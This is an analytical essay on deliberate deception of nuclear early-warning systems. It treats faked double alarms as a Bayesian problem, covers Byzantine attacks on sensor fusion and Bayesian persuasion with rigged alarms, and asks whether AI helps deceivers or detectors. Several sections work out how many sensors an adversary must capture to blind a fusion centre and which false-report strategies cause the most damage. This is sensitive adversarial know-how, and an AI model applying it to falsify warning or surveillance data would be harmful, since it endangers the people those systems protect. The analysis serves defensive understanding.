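*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985) estimated how often two accidental alarms would overlap in the American system. NORAD called six threat assessment conferences over false alarms between 1978 and 1980, which Marsh took as a rate of about one a year. The calculation treats the alarms as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random, independently of one another, and at a steady average rate.

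Marsh reasoned that a false double alarm could cause a launch only if the two alarms overlapped for at least three minutes, the time allowed for carrying out a launch order. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which works out to about once in 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, which arrive sooner and leave a shorter window, the figure is about 58,400 years. The true intervals would be longer, because Marsh counted any two alarms as a match, while the rule requires one from each type of sensor. Under a policy of launching on a single type of sensor, the same alarm rate could put the decision before a president about once a year.

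The independence assumption was doubtful even for accidents. According to Marsh, the sensor sites' own displays showed no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. The errors therefore arose in the processing and communication of warning data, where a single fault, such as the component failure of June 1980, could falsify satellite and radar reports at the same time.

Some warning systems still share equipment. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines an American warning manual from 2011, which may since have been replaced. The manual bases strategic warning on both infrared satellites and radar, a safeguard that China probably lacks, according to Richter and Tom (2026) in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. The same satellites also supply a faster regional warning system, whose users accept more false reports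 in exchange for speed. Hayes notes that bad data from the satellites could affect both systems at once. According to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never eliminate them.

Marsh briefly notes that sabotage would shorten the expected wait for a false double alarm but does not estimate by how much. If a saboteur faked both alarms once a century on average, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to just under 100. Lengthening the expected wait for an accidental double alarm to a million years would barely change that result.

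### Adding the deceiver

Let s be the chance, in an hour without an attack, that a deceiver makes both sensors report one. A false double alarm can now arise by coincidence or by design, so its chance is roughly f² + s. The probability of an attack after two alarms becomes roughly

p·d² / (p·d² + (1−p)(f² + s)).

If s is 1 in 10,000, the 100 million hours contain about 10,000 faked double alarms, along with the 9,801 real ones and the 100 coincidences. The probability of an attack after two alarms falls from 99 percent to about 49 percent. If s is 1 in 1,000, it falls to about 9 percent, the same as after a single alarm when nobody was faking. Once the observer has allowed for the deceiver, the second alarm then only doubles the odds of an attack, whereas an independent second alarm would have multiplied them by 990.

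Better sensors do not solve this problem. The table shows the probability of an attack after two alarms, for the sensors in the example and for sensors that raise false alarms one-thousandth as often.

| Chance of a faked double alarm per quiet hour (s) | Sensors with f = 1 in 1,000 | Sensors with f = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49.3% | 49.5% |
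| 1 in 1,000 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

When f² is much smaller than s, it has little effect on the result. If the sensors also detect nearly every attack, the probability that a double alarm is real is close to p / (p + s), where p is the chance of an attack and s is the chance of a fake. When p and s are equal, a double alarm is about as likely to be false as true, however good the sensors are.

Unlike stray sunlight, a deceiver has a reason to make the sensors agree, so their errors can't be treated as independent. A deceiver who knows that operators require both types of evidence will try to supply both, and one trick may be enough. A real rocket launched to mislead is both hot and visible to radar. False data inserted after the sensors' reports are combined could make the sensors appear to agree without affecting either one.

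Dual phenomenology still helps if it makes deception harder. Faking two kinds of evidence consistently should usually be harder than faking one, so the rule may make s smaller. The size of that benefit depends on what the deceiver can do, so analysts can't calculate it by squaring the sensors' error rate.

A deceiver can also time a fake alarm for a crisis, when it is most believable. The caller who impersonated India's foreign minister in 2008 did so two days after the Mumbai attacks began. A leader would normally be right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis. If the chance of an attack rose tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 per hour, a single alarm from an undeceived sensor would make an attack about 50 percent likely instead of 9 percent. But if the chance of a fake that triggers two alarms also rose tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per hour, the probability of an attack after two alarms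 would remain about 50 percent.

### When agreement becomes suspicious

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied the same weakness in other kinds of evidence. In one example, a witness at a police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They assumed that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, with each witness picking the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt rises until the third unanimous identification but never reaches 95 percent. Each further identification is better evidence of a biased line-up than of guilt, and after thirteen unanimous witnesses the probability of guilt has fallen to about 52 percent.

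The warning example shows a weaker version of this effect. If a deceiver could fake twenty sensors as reliably as two, with s still at 1 in 10,000, a successful fake would set off all twenty every time. A real attack would do so only 82 percent of the time, because each sensor misses 1 attack in 100. Twenty alarms out of twenty would therefore leave the probability of an attack at about 45 percent, slightly lower than after two alarms out of two. This assumes the deceiver does not think to leave one sensor quiet.

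Gunn and colleagues also give a cryptography example with nearly the same formula as the warning example. A common test for prime numbers wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four, so k repetitions should reduce the error to 4⁻ᵏ or less. But a memory fault could make the computer pass every number it tests. If the chance of such a fault is p_f, the overall error is 4⁻ᵏ(1 − p_f) + p_f, which no number of repetitions can bring below p_f. Similarly, s sets a lower limit on the chance of a false double alarm.

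These faults and biased line-ups are mostly accidents, which an investigator could in principle count. A deceiver's success rate is harder to estimate.

### Why the false-alarm record does not reveal s

Operators can estimate f by watching their sensors in quiet conditions, but even this estimate is uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the evidence behind a warning system's error rates may be so thin that the rates are "fuzzy". Hayes adds that no public figures show how many events the present American system detects and dismisses each day. For an earlier period, Marsh reports that conferences to evaluate possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983.

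A longer record would improve the estimate of f but could be misleading about s, because the chance of a faked double alarm changes over time. Forty years is about 350,000 hours. If operators had seen no faked double alarm in that time, and the hourly chance had been constant, they could be 95 percent confident that it was below about 1 in 117,000, and at that level two alarms would still make an attack about 91 percent likely. But a rival might develop a method in the thirty-ninth year and save it for a single use, in which case the first thirty-nine years would contain no evidence about it.

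Faking an alarm in peacetime would give the victim a chance to discover and fix the weakness. An observer would therefore expect no past fakes whether the rival lacks this ability or is holding it in reserve.

Gunn and colleagues describe a similar problem in testing whether a number is prime. The usual calculation starts from how common primes are among random numbers, but that frequency is useless when an opponent has chosen the number, hoping to pass off a non-prime as prime. The relevant question is then how likely the attempt is to succeed. For a warning system, estimating this would require intelligence about the rival and attempts to deceive one's own sensors. Both sources are incomplete, partly because a friendly team can test only the methods it thinks of. The National Academies note more generally that people must recognise, or at least anticipate, a source of systematic uncertainty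 before they can study and correct for it.

### Real alarms that nobody believes

An observer who allows for deception also doubts real alarms. Suppose a president will retaliate before impact only if an attack is at least 90 percent likely. Two alarms are enough when there is no deceiver, but when there is one, the president must also believe that s is no higher than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. A president who puts s at 1 in 10,000 will reject every double alarm, including all 9,801 caused by a real attack, and so will miss those attacks even though both sensors worked.

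The president's decision depends on the estimated value of s. A rival could therefore make the victim miss a real attack without faking any alarms, just by convincing the victim that it could fake them. Conversely, a president who assumes that s is zero when it is really 1 in 10,000 will retaliate after every double alarm, and about half the time the accused country will not have attacked.

Better sensors can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks when the false alarms are accidental. If a rival is deliberately deceiving the observer and the sensors are already good enough, the observer can reduce both errors only by making deception harder and knowing that it is harder.

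Observers can also dismiss accurate readings without being deceived, if an innocent explanation is available. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts how two American privates in Hawaii saw more than 50 aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away, on the morning of 7 December 1941. One of them, Joseph Lockard, tested the equipment and found no fault. When he reported the contact, headquarters told him the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. Soon afterwards 353 Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. Lockard had ruled out f, but the bombers were another way to get the same reading without an attack. No one had planted that explanation, whereas Germany had planted the exercise story it used against the Soviet Union earlier that year.

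### Captured sensors

So far the deceiver has faked both alarms by unspecified means. Engineers who study sensor networks have analysed a more specific threat, in which an adversary takes control of some sensors and uses them to send false reports. They call these sensors Byzantine, after a thought experiment in computer science about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

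In *Distributed Detection in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2009), Marano, Matta and Tong analysed a network of sensors that observe the same situation and send short reports to a fusion centre, which decides whether a signal is present. An adversary controls a fraction of the sensors, and the centre does not know which ones. Normally the centre's chance of error shrinks exponentially as it adds sensors. Marano, Matta and Tong worked out which false reports would slow this improvement the most. They assumed, unrealistically, that the captured sensors know whether the signal is present, so their results describe a worst case.

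Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, analysed captured sensors that know only their own readings. Each sensor sends a one or a zero, for "signal" or "no signal". A captured sensor changes a zero to a one with probability P₁₀, and a one to a zero with probability P₀₁. The centre is "blind" if a report of "signal" is equally likely whether or not the signal exists, because its best guess is then the one it would have made without any sensors. Setting the two chances equal gives

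α = 1 / (P₁₀ + P₀₁).

The adversary needs to capture the fewest sensors when both probabilities are 1, meaning that captured sensors always reverse their readings. The critical fraction is then one half. At that fraction, with the earlier example's values of d = 0.99 and f = 0.001, a randomly chosen sensor would report an attack 50 percent of the time, both during an attack and in a quiet hour. The reports would therefore not help distinguish the two, and adding sensors would not change this.

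If the adversary controls fewer than half of the sensors, a majority vote can still give the right answer. Suppose the adversary controls 40 of 100 sensors and makes them report falsely. About 60 sensors will report an attack when there is one, and about 40 when there is not. A majority vote would almost never be wrong, because nearly all of the 60 other sensors would be right.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) repeats the common summary that, with very many sensors, blinding the centre always takes half of them. Fewer are enough if the captured sensors know whether an attack is under way, as Marano, Matta and Tong assumed, because they can then all report the opposite of the truth. The reports carry no information once the captured share, α, reaches (d − f) / (1 + d − f), where d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm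 rate. This threshold is 49.7 percent for the accurate sensors in the example, but 29 percent for poor sensors with d = 0.7 and f = 0.3. An attacker would know whether its own attack was under way, so a state that feared this kind of capture should not assume that an attacker would need half the sensors.

Several of the model's other assumptions fit nuclear warning badly. Kailkhura and colleagues assume that the sensors are identical and err independently, that each captured sensor acts on its own, that the centre knows what fraction the adversary controls, and that both the centre and its communication links are sound. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose in NORAD's computers, which did the job of the fusion centre.

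Nuclear warning also relies on a small number of sensor types. If there were two types and an adversary could reverse the reports of one, it would control half the reports. In the running example, the operators would nearly always see one alarm and one all-clear, whether or not an attack was under way. If they required alarms from both types before believing an attack was real, they would believe only about 1 real attack in 100.

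If an adversary always reversed a sensor's reports, the tampering would be easy to notice, because that sensor would sound the alarm through every quiet hour. *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) found that constant reversal is not always the most damaging strategy either. The analysis by Kailkhura and colleagues implies that when attacks are as rare as 1 in 10,000 hours, an adversary who wants the most wrong reports should turn all-clears into alarms and leave real alarms alone.

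A state planning a surprise attack has a narrower aim, since it needs one wrong reading at a particular time. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* considers captured sensors that coordinate with one another and sometimes report honestly to avoid exposure. One defence is to exclude sensors whose reports depart from the expected statistics. This would do little against a captured sensor that had reported honestly for years, for the same reason that a clean record is weak evidence about s.

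More detailed sensor reports make the adversary's task harder, at least if the adversary does not understand them. *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013) studied sensors that report one of several levels instead of a one or a zero. In its model, captured sensors know neither the truth nor how readings correspond to levels. Security improved greatly as the number of levels grew. For example, if captured sensors replace the correct level with one of the others at random, the adversary must capture half the sensors to blind the centre when there are two levels, but three quarters when there are four.

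A few sensors that the adversary cannot reach may be more useful than many that it can. López-Valcarce and Romero (2017) showed that false data from compromised sensors can push a surveillance network's chance of detection arbitrarily low, and that securing a small subset of sensors makes detection more robust. Suppose the running example has a third sensor, as accurate as the others, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the deceiver fakes the first two together. If the third is independent and out of the deceiver's reach, three alarms make an attack 99.9 percent likely. If the observer is wrong to believe this and the deceiver can fake all three together just as often, the probability is back at 49 percent.

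## Whether a perfectly rational observer can be deceived

An observer who knows how often a rival fakes alarms can use Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust an alarm. A perfect reasoner might therefore seem impossible to deceive, because it knows that rivals lie, works out how often a lie would produce the evidence it sees, and discounts that evidence by the right amount.

Part of this argument is a theorem about how an observer revises its estimate of the probability of an attack. If the observer has the right picture of the world and of the rival, the average of its possible estimates after seeing the evidence, weighted by how often each occurs, equals its original estimate. A rival can't raise that average by lying more, because each extra false alarm makes every alarm less convincing.

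The theorem doesn't imply that the observer's beliefs will be close to the truth on any particular night. It also covers only beliefs, while a rival mostly cares about what the observer does.

### A commander who knows the alarm is rigged

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a deceiver can achieve within these limits. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Without evidence the judge would acquit everyone, and after a thorough investigation she would convict only the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent, and reports each result honestly. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor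 designed the investigation to get convictions. Convicting is still a rational response to each incriminating result.

The same reasoning applies to a warning system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is under way on 20 of every 100 nights in a severe crisis, and that a commander will retaliate if an attack is at least 50 percent likely. Someone who wants the commander to retaliate controls the alarm, and sounds it during all 20 attacks and falsely on 20 of the 80 calm nights.

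The alarm therefore sounds on 40 nights, and half of those alarms are false. When it sounds, an attack is exactly 50 percent likely, so the commander retaliates. On the other 60 nights the alarm is silent, and the commander knows there is no attack. The commander's average belief is still 20 percent, as the theorem requires, because it is 50 percent on 40 nights and zero on 60.

| Alarm | Nights with retaliation | Retaliation without an attack | Attacks missed |
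|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Honest | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Faked on a quarter of calm nights | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Faked on half of calm nights | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The last row shows why the sender stops at a quarter. If the alarm also sounded on 40 calm nights, an attack would be only 33 percent likely when it sounded, and the commander would ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that in many such problems, the sender's best scheme leaves the target certain of the truth when it does what the sender least wants, and exactly undecided otherwise. They assume that an undecided target does what the sender prefers. If it did not, the sender would have to fake slightly fewer alarms.

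By retaliating when the probability of an attack reaches 50 percent, the commander treats a mistaken retaliation and a missed attack as equally bad. The rigged alarm leads to 20 errors in 100 nights, the same number as having no alarm. A deceiver can't leave an observer who knows the scheme worse off than having no alarm, because the observer could always ignore it. But this guarantee covers only the commander's interests, not those of the country that the commander wrongly attacks on 20 nights.

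On those nights the commander thinks an attack is 50 percent likely when there is none, because the sender wanted to create that belief. This is engineered misperception, even though the commander has made no error in reasoning.

The sender can deceive a more cautious commander much less often. If the commander retaliates only when the probability of an attack reaches t, and the initial probability is lower than t, the sender can cause at most (1 − t)/t mistaken retaliations for each real attack. That limit is one mistaken retaliation per real attack at a threshold of 50 percent, and one per nine real attacks at 90 percent. At the 90 percent threshold, the sender could fake an alarm on only about 2 of the 80 calm nights.

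The limit also falls as real attacks become rarer. If an attack occurs on one night in 10,000 and the threshold is 90 percent, the sender can cause a mistaken retaliation at most about once in 90,000 nights, or once in 246 years. A rational observer is therefore easiest to manipulate when it has good reason to fear a real attack.

A sender can use the same method to hide attacks. Suppose that in a severe crisis an attack is under way on 60 nights in 100. The commander, whose threshold is again 50 percent, would retaliate without further evidence. The sender gives an all-clear on all 40 calm nights and on 40 of the 60 nights with an attack. An attack is then 50 percent likely after an all-clear, so the commander is undecided and, under the same assumption about ties, holds fire during two-thirds of the attacks.

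### When the sender is secretive or lacks full control

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a policy in advance and that the target knows the policy. They argue that this is realistic for American prosecutors, who must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, and for drug companies, which must register their trials. The assumption fits poorly for a state that planned to fake a nuclear attack, because it would not announce how often it meant to do so.

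The rigged alarm works only if the sender can commit to a rule for sounding it. A sender who can choose each night will want to sound it on every calm night. A commander who understands this learns nothing from the alarm, still thinks an attack is 20 percent likely, and never retaliates. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as one in any other communication game. The 20 mistaken retaliations are therefore the most a sender could cause if the commander understands the situation correctly.

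A sender's technical limits can have the same effect as a promise. If the sender tries to fake an alarm on every calm night but succeeds only a quarter of the time, and the commander knows this, the result is the same as under the committed scheme. If the sender succeeded only one time in ten, an attack would be 71 percent likely after an alarm, and the commander would wrongly retaliate on 8 nights. If the sender succeeded half the time, the commander would ignore every alarm and miss all 20 attacks. Raising the sender's known skill from moderate to high therefore changes the commander's error from mistaken retaliation to missed attacks.

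The worst outcomes occur when the commander is wrong about the sender's skill. Suppose the commander believes that one in ten attempts at deception succeeds, but half do. The alarm sounds on 60 of 100 nights. Each time, the commander thinks an attack is 71 percent likely and retaliates, but only a third of the alarms are real, so 40 of the retaliations are mistaken. The commander's beliefs are now wrong on average as well as on particular nights, because the theorem holds only if the commander has a correct picture of the sender. Better reasoning would not necessarily help, since the sender keeps the true success rate secret.

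A careful commander would consider several possible success rates and weight them by likelihood. If those weights were sound, the commander would be right on average across all possible rivals. But the commander faces only one rival, which may be unusually skilled.

The sender also needs full control of the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that an unexpected witness could upset the prosecutor's plan. An independent sensor would undermine the rigged alarm in the same way. Suppose the commander has a second sensor that the sender can't tamper with, which detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one calm night in 1,000. When the rigged alarm sounds, the probability of an attack rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent if the second sensor also sounds, and falls to about 1 percent if it doesn't.

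The sender must also know how likely the commander considered an attack before the alarm. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who lacks this knowledge. In the warning example, a sender who thinks the commander's initial estimate is 20 percent will fake alarms on a quarter of calm nights. If the estimate is really 10 percent, an alarm raises it to only 31 percent, and the scheme fails. Governments rarely publish such estimates, so a cautious deceiver would have to fake fewer alarms than the ideal scheme allows.

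The model may understate the danger because its prosecutor can't affect whether a defendant is guilty, while a state that hides an attack often also decides whether to attack. If it learned that it could hide two attacks in three, it might attack more often.

### Incentives to misrepresent

Governments also mislead each other when neither wants war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why rational states fight, given that fighting is costly for both. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each $20. Each can expect to gain $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than $30.

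Even rational states may fail to find a settlement that both prefer to war, because each has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. A state can exaggerate its resolve to win concessions, or hide its strength so that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed.

Fearon models a state, A, that must decide how much disputed territory to seize. The other state, B, can first announce what it would fight for, and faces no penalty for bluffing. If A seized less after a tough announcement, B would always make one, whether or not it meant to fight. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement and seizes the same amount whatever B says. The risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

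A has not fallen for a lie, but it would also ignore a sincere warning. In July 1914 Germany's secretary of state wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning did little to change German leaders' minds because they knew that Russia had a reason to bluff, but Russia did fight.

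States can make a warning more believable by making it expensive, for example by mobilising troops or stationing them abroad, because a bluffing state would be less willing to pay. However, Fearon points out that such signals may themselves increase the risk of war. This is a problem for anyone watching for a surprise attack, because an attacker would mobilise too.

Concealment can leave a rational rival badly mistaken even if nobody lies. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its army than Russia did. It might have won concessions by explaining this, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to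 work.

Fearon's argument also applies to the ability to fake an attack. A state may lie by denying that it has this ability, or by claiming to have it so that its rival will distrust real alarms. A convincing demonstration would reveal the method. Two perfectly rational rivals could therefore remain uncertain about each other's skill at deception, the factor that mattered most in the commander's calculations.

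*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's framework to states racing to build superintelligence. It gives more weight to his other explanation for war, that states may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. If that is right, even rivals who saw each other's forces perfectly might fight.

### How naive players help a liar

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) starts from a puzzle about the Normandy landings. The Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an invasion at Calais. In standard game theory this should have achieved nothing, because the two sides had opposed interests. Any information that helped the Germans would have hurt the Allies, so the Allies would have sent none, and the Germans, knowing this, would have ignored whatever they saw. In fact the Germans put too many of their defences at Calais.

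Crawford's explanation is that some people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest listeners believe what they hear, and slightly more sophisticated senders lie to them. Some listeners expect lies and take each message to mean its opposite, so a sender who anticipates this can deceive them with the truth. Crawford also includes fully sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and choose the best response to the mixture.

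If sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of naive listener. A sophisticated listener may then lose as well, because it can't tell which kind of sender it faces and must respond to both in the same way. If most senders are naive, the response that works best on average may be the wrong one to a sophisticated sender.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 states each announce a military exercise near a rival's border. Ninety are telling the truth, and ten are using the exercise to prepare an attack. A rival that can't tell them apart is right to think each exercise is 90 percent likely to be harmless. If the rivals all stand down on that basis, the ten attacks will take them by surprise.

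Whether this counts as deception depends on what the word means. Crawford's 2003 abstract describes cases in which rational players exploit naive ones "but are not themselves fooled". Crawford's 2019 lecture, *Deceived while Rational?*, explains why sophisticated listeners might let themselves be "deceived" (the quotation marks are Crawford's). The two descriptions are compatible if the listener correctly judges the odds of being lied to but still loses to a particular liar.

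If sophisticated players are common on both sides, the messages stop affecting the outcome. So two rivals who knew each other to be perfect reasoners would gain nothing from this kind of lie. The protection would be weaker if a perfect reasoner only advised a more gullible leader, since a deceiver could aim the message at the leader.

Assuming that every message is a lie does not protect an observer either. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. A defeated general, Cao Cao, can escape by an easy main road or by the difficult Huarong road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong road and lights campfires that reveal his position. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick to keep him off that road, so he takes it and is caught.

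Real people are more trusting than standard theory predicts. Crawford describes a 2010 experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver. The receiver earned most by choosing the true number, while the sender sometimes preferred that the receiver choose a number one or two higher. When the difference was two, theory predicted that the receiver would ignore the report and choose 3. The senders exaggerated but revealed more of the truth than theory predicted, and the receivers trusted the reports more than was good for them, whereas a perfect reasoner would have corrected for the exaggeration.

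A perfectly rational observer could still struggle to recognize an enemy that had always told the truth. Crawford mentions a model by Joel Sobel in which friendly senders are always honest and enemies are honest until they have an important enough opportunity to lie, so the two have identical records until then.

### Unreliable data and the cost of combining them

All of these models assume that fully rational players can work out everything that follows from their evidence. If two analysts with the same information reach different conclusions because the problem is too complicated, Fearon counts that as a failure of full rationality. No real computer, however intelligent, meets this standard.

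Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that two obstacles would remain even with very powerful computers. Geist mainly asks whether AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, but both obstacles also affect warning of an attack. Lin explains them in plain terms in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), a review of the book.

Even a perfectly rational observer may not know how reliable its data are. A report of troop movements could be disinformation, and a sensor could be faulty. To interpret such data, the observer needs a theory of which reports to ignore and which to discount, but it can't get that theory from the same reports without already knowing which to trust. More data may help, but they could be unreliable too.

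In an earlier article for War on the Rocks, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) reached the same conclusion about software that combines reports from many sensors. They wrote that wrong assumptions will produce wrong conclusions "even in the hands of human-machine teams or superintelligent AI". The commander who misjudged the sender's success rate made this kind of error.

Greater intelligence does not by itself reveal which data are genuine. If honest and dishonest sources would have produced exactly the same evidence, an observer of any intelligence has to rely on what it believed beforehand. Observers can still learn by testing their own sensors, comparing reports with later events, and using physical laws that no deceiver can change.

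The other obstacle is the amount of computation needed to combine the data. Suppose an analyst has 30 reports, each of which could be true or false. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would get through all of them in about a second. With 60 reports, it would need more than 36 years. Each new report may rule out some explanations, but it also doubles the number of combinations. Geist argues that a complete picture of a battlefield would require solving problems of this kind, and that the computing power needed grows faster than anyone could supply it.

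Better algorithms can often avoid checking every combination, but computer scientists know of no method that is always fast. They had long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to find out whether a logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of its variables. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by one of its models, that the hypothesis is false. The proof rests on an algorithm whose running time eventually grows more slowly than exponentially.

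The result weakens the theoretical basis for claims that such problems are hard, but it does not help a battlefield computer. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the result also does not establish that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, at least in theory.

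Lin is more optimistic than Geist about the practical consequences. Results of this kind concern the worst case, and a computer may cope well with the situations that a commander actually meets. Designers who understand the problem may be able to show that the worst cases will not arise. They can also settle for an approximate answer, which often takes far less computation. Lin warns that the guarantees behind such methods no longer hold if their simplifying assumptions are wrong.

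Both caveats are weaker against a deceiver because an opponent, unlike nature, has a reason to produce the hardest possible case. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that adversaries could exploit the flaws in approximate methods. Approximations are also more useful for some questions than others. If software places a missile launcher a short distance from its true position, the error may not matter. But if an exercise and an attack explain the same evidence almost equally well, a nearly optimal answer could be the wrong one.

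Complexity matters less for warning of a mass missile attack than for finding hidden submarines. Hundreds of rising missiles would produce a clear pattern, and checking whether they follow plausible paths is routine. The comparison that ended the alarm of June 1980 took little computation. Complexity matters more when a deceiver leaves few direct traces and the observer must infer an attack from thousands of ambiguous reports.

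### Whether faking or detecting is easier

Geist and Blumenthal expect AI to help deceivers more than it helps those trying to detect them. A deceiver knows the truth and can assume that its adversary is searching for signs of it. It can also build a detailed model of its own forces from its own records, while the adversary has only incomplete and possibly false data about them.

They also point to generative adversarial networks, in which one program makes fakes, another tries to identify them, and each learns from the other's results. The fakes can be very convincing, but the program that makes them gets the detector's verdict on each attempt. A state preparing to fake a nuclear attack could not ask its rival which practice attempts looked real. It would have to build a copy of the rival's system, and any mistake in the copy might expose the real attempt.

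Detectors are also short of examples. Geist and Blumenthal note that software needs genuine samples to recognise a fake, and that adversaries will try to limit access to the genuine ones. Nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear missile attack, so an observer must rely on test launches and physics. The deceiver has the same problem, because it has never seen how such an attack would look to its rival's sensors.

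Whether the deceiver or the victim has the advantage depends partly on whose equipment the deception concerns. Lin observes that a state generally knows its own systems better than its adversary does and can test countermeasures on them. This knowledge helps the deceiver when a state hides its own missiles or disguises a launch as an exercise, but it helps the victim when a state tries to make a rival's sensors report an attack that is not happening, because the victim knows how those sensors normally behave.

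Lin's historical examples mostly concern hiding and protecting forces. When defenders built systems to shoot down ballistic missiles, their opponents added multiple warheads and devices to help them get through. When radar exposed bombers, crews flew lower, jammed the radar and released chaff, a cloud of reflective material. These cases show that a vulnerable state will usually respond to better detection, but they provide less evidence about whether anyone could fake a complete attack.

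A real attack has to leave physical traces. Rising missiles emit heat, and once their engines stop, gravity largely determines their path. All sensors tracking the same missile should show it in the same place. Faking an attack means supplying every trace the victim will check, at the right time and place, and hiding one means suppressing or explaining away every trace. Either way, one inconsistency may be enough for the victim to discover the deception.

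The benefit of this depends on how many checks the victim can make. Suppose each check independently has a 20 percent chance of exposing a fake. A fake would survive two checks 64 percent of the time, but ten checks only 11 percent.

Time limits the number of checks an observer can make, and thinking faster only partly helps. A superintelligence could compare all the available readings almost instantly, but it would still have to wait for a missile to rise into a radar's view. In the 1970s, a deceiver who fooled the American satellites would not have needed to fool the older radars until roughly halfway through a long-range missile's flight.

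If two opponents are equally able, convincingly faking a mass attack should be harder than exposing the fake, provided the victim has several independent sensors and time to use them. Leaving the victim unsure should be easier, because the deceiver only has to make the evidence ambiguous. Hiding a small attack, or disguising preparations for a large one, may be easier still.

A fake attack also becomes harder to sustain over time, because more sensors should be detecting the missiles, and after about half an hour the lack of explosions would expose it. A state that can wait that long before responding does not have to identify the fake any earlier, but one that plans to launch before impact has to decide while the deception may still be working.

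## Who would gain from faking an attack

A state that made its rival's sensors show an incoming attack would risk retaliation, and a more convincing fake would increase that risk. If the rival planned to launch on warning and believed the alarm, the deceiver could lose its cities without having fired anything. A government that considered nuclear retaliation 10,000 times as bad as the fake was useful would go ahead only if the chance of provoking retaliation was below 1 in 10,000.

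In the earlier example of the rigged alarm, someone wanted the commander to retaliate. The government that the retaliation would hit is unlikely to want that. A deceiver would need to have a goal that the fake could achieve without a strike, have reason to think the strike would hit someone else, or be unusually indifferent to being struck.

### Motives that do not need the victim to strike

An attacker that fears retaliation can try to make a real attack look like another state's work. It escapes retaliation if the victim strikes the wrong country, or if the victim is too unsure of the culprit to respond at all.

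A deceiver may also want to learn how a rival responds. The CIA sent ghost aircraft towards Cuba in 1962 because it wanted Soviet operators to switch on their radars, and a real battle would have ruined the experiment. Studying a nuclear warning system this way would be harder. A small fake might reveal which sensors detect it and how quickly word reaches the leaders, but it would show little about how they would respond to a mass attack. A fake large enough to show that might lead them to launch.

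A state planning a real attack might first use false alarms to weaken the victim's trust in its sensors. This works only if the victim holds fire during both the false alarms and the attack. But the victim trusts its sensors most when the first fake arrives, so it is most likely to launch then. It may also find and repair the weakness that the fakes exploit. Crude fakes could work better than good ones, because the victim would recognize them as fake before doing anything drastic but might still doubt the next alarm.

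A government that wants to coerce a rival into a concession must make it fear an attack that has not yet begun. Faking missiles in flight would work poorly, because the rival would have no time to negotiate and no reason to expect that conceding would stop the missiles. Faking preparations, such as by moving launchers out of their bases, would leave time to bargain. A rival that believed an attack was coming might still strike first, although the deceiver does not need it to.

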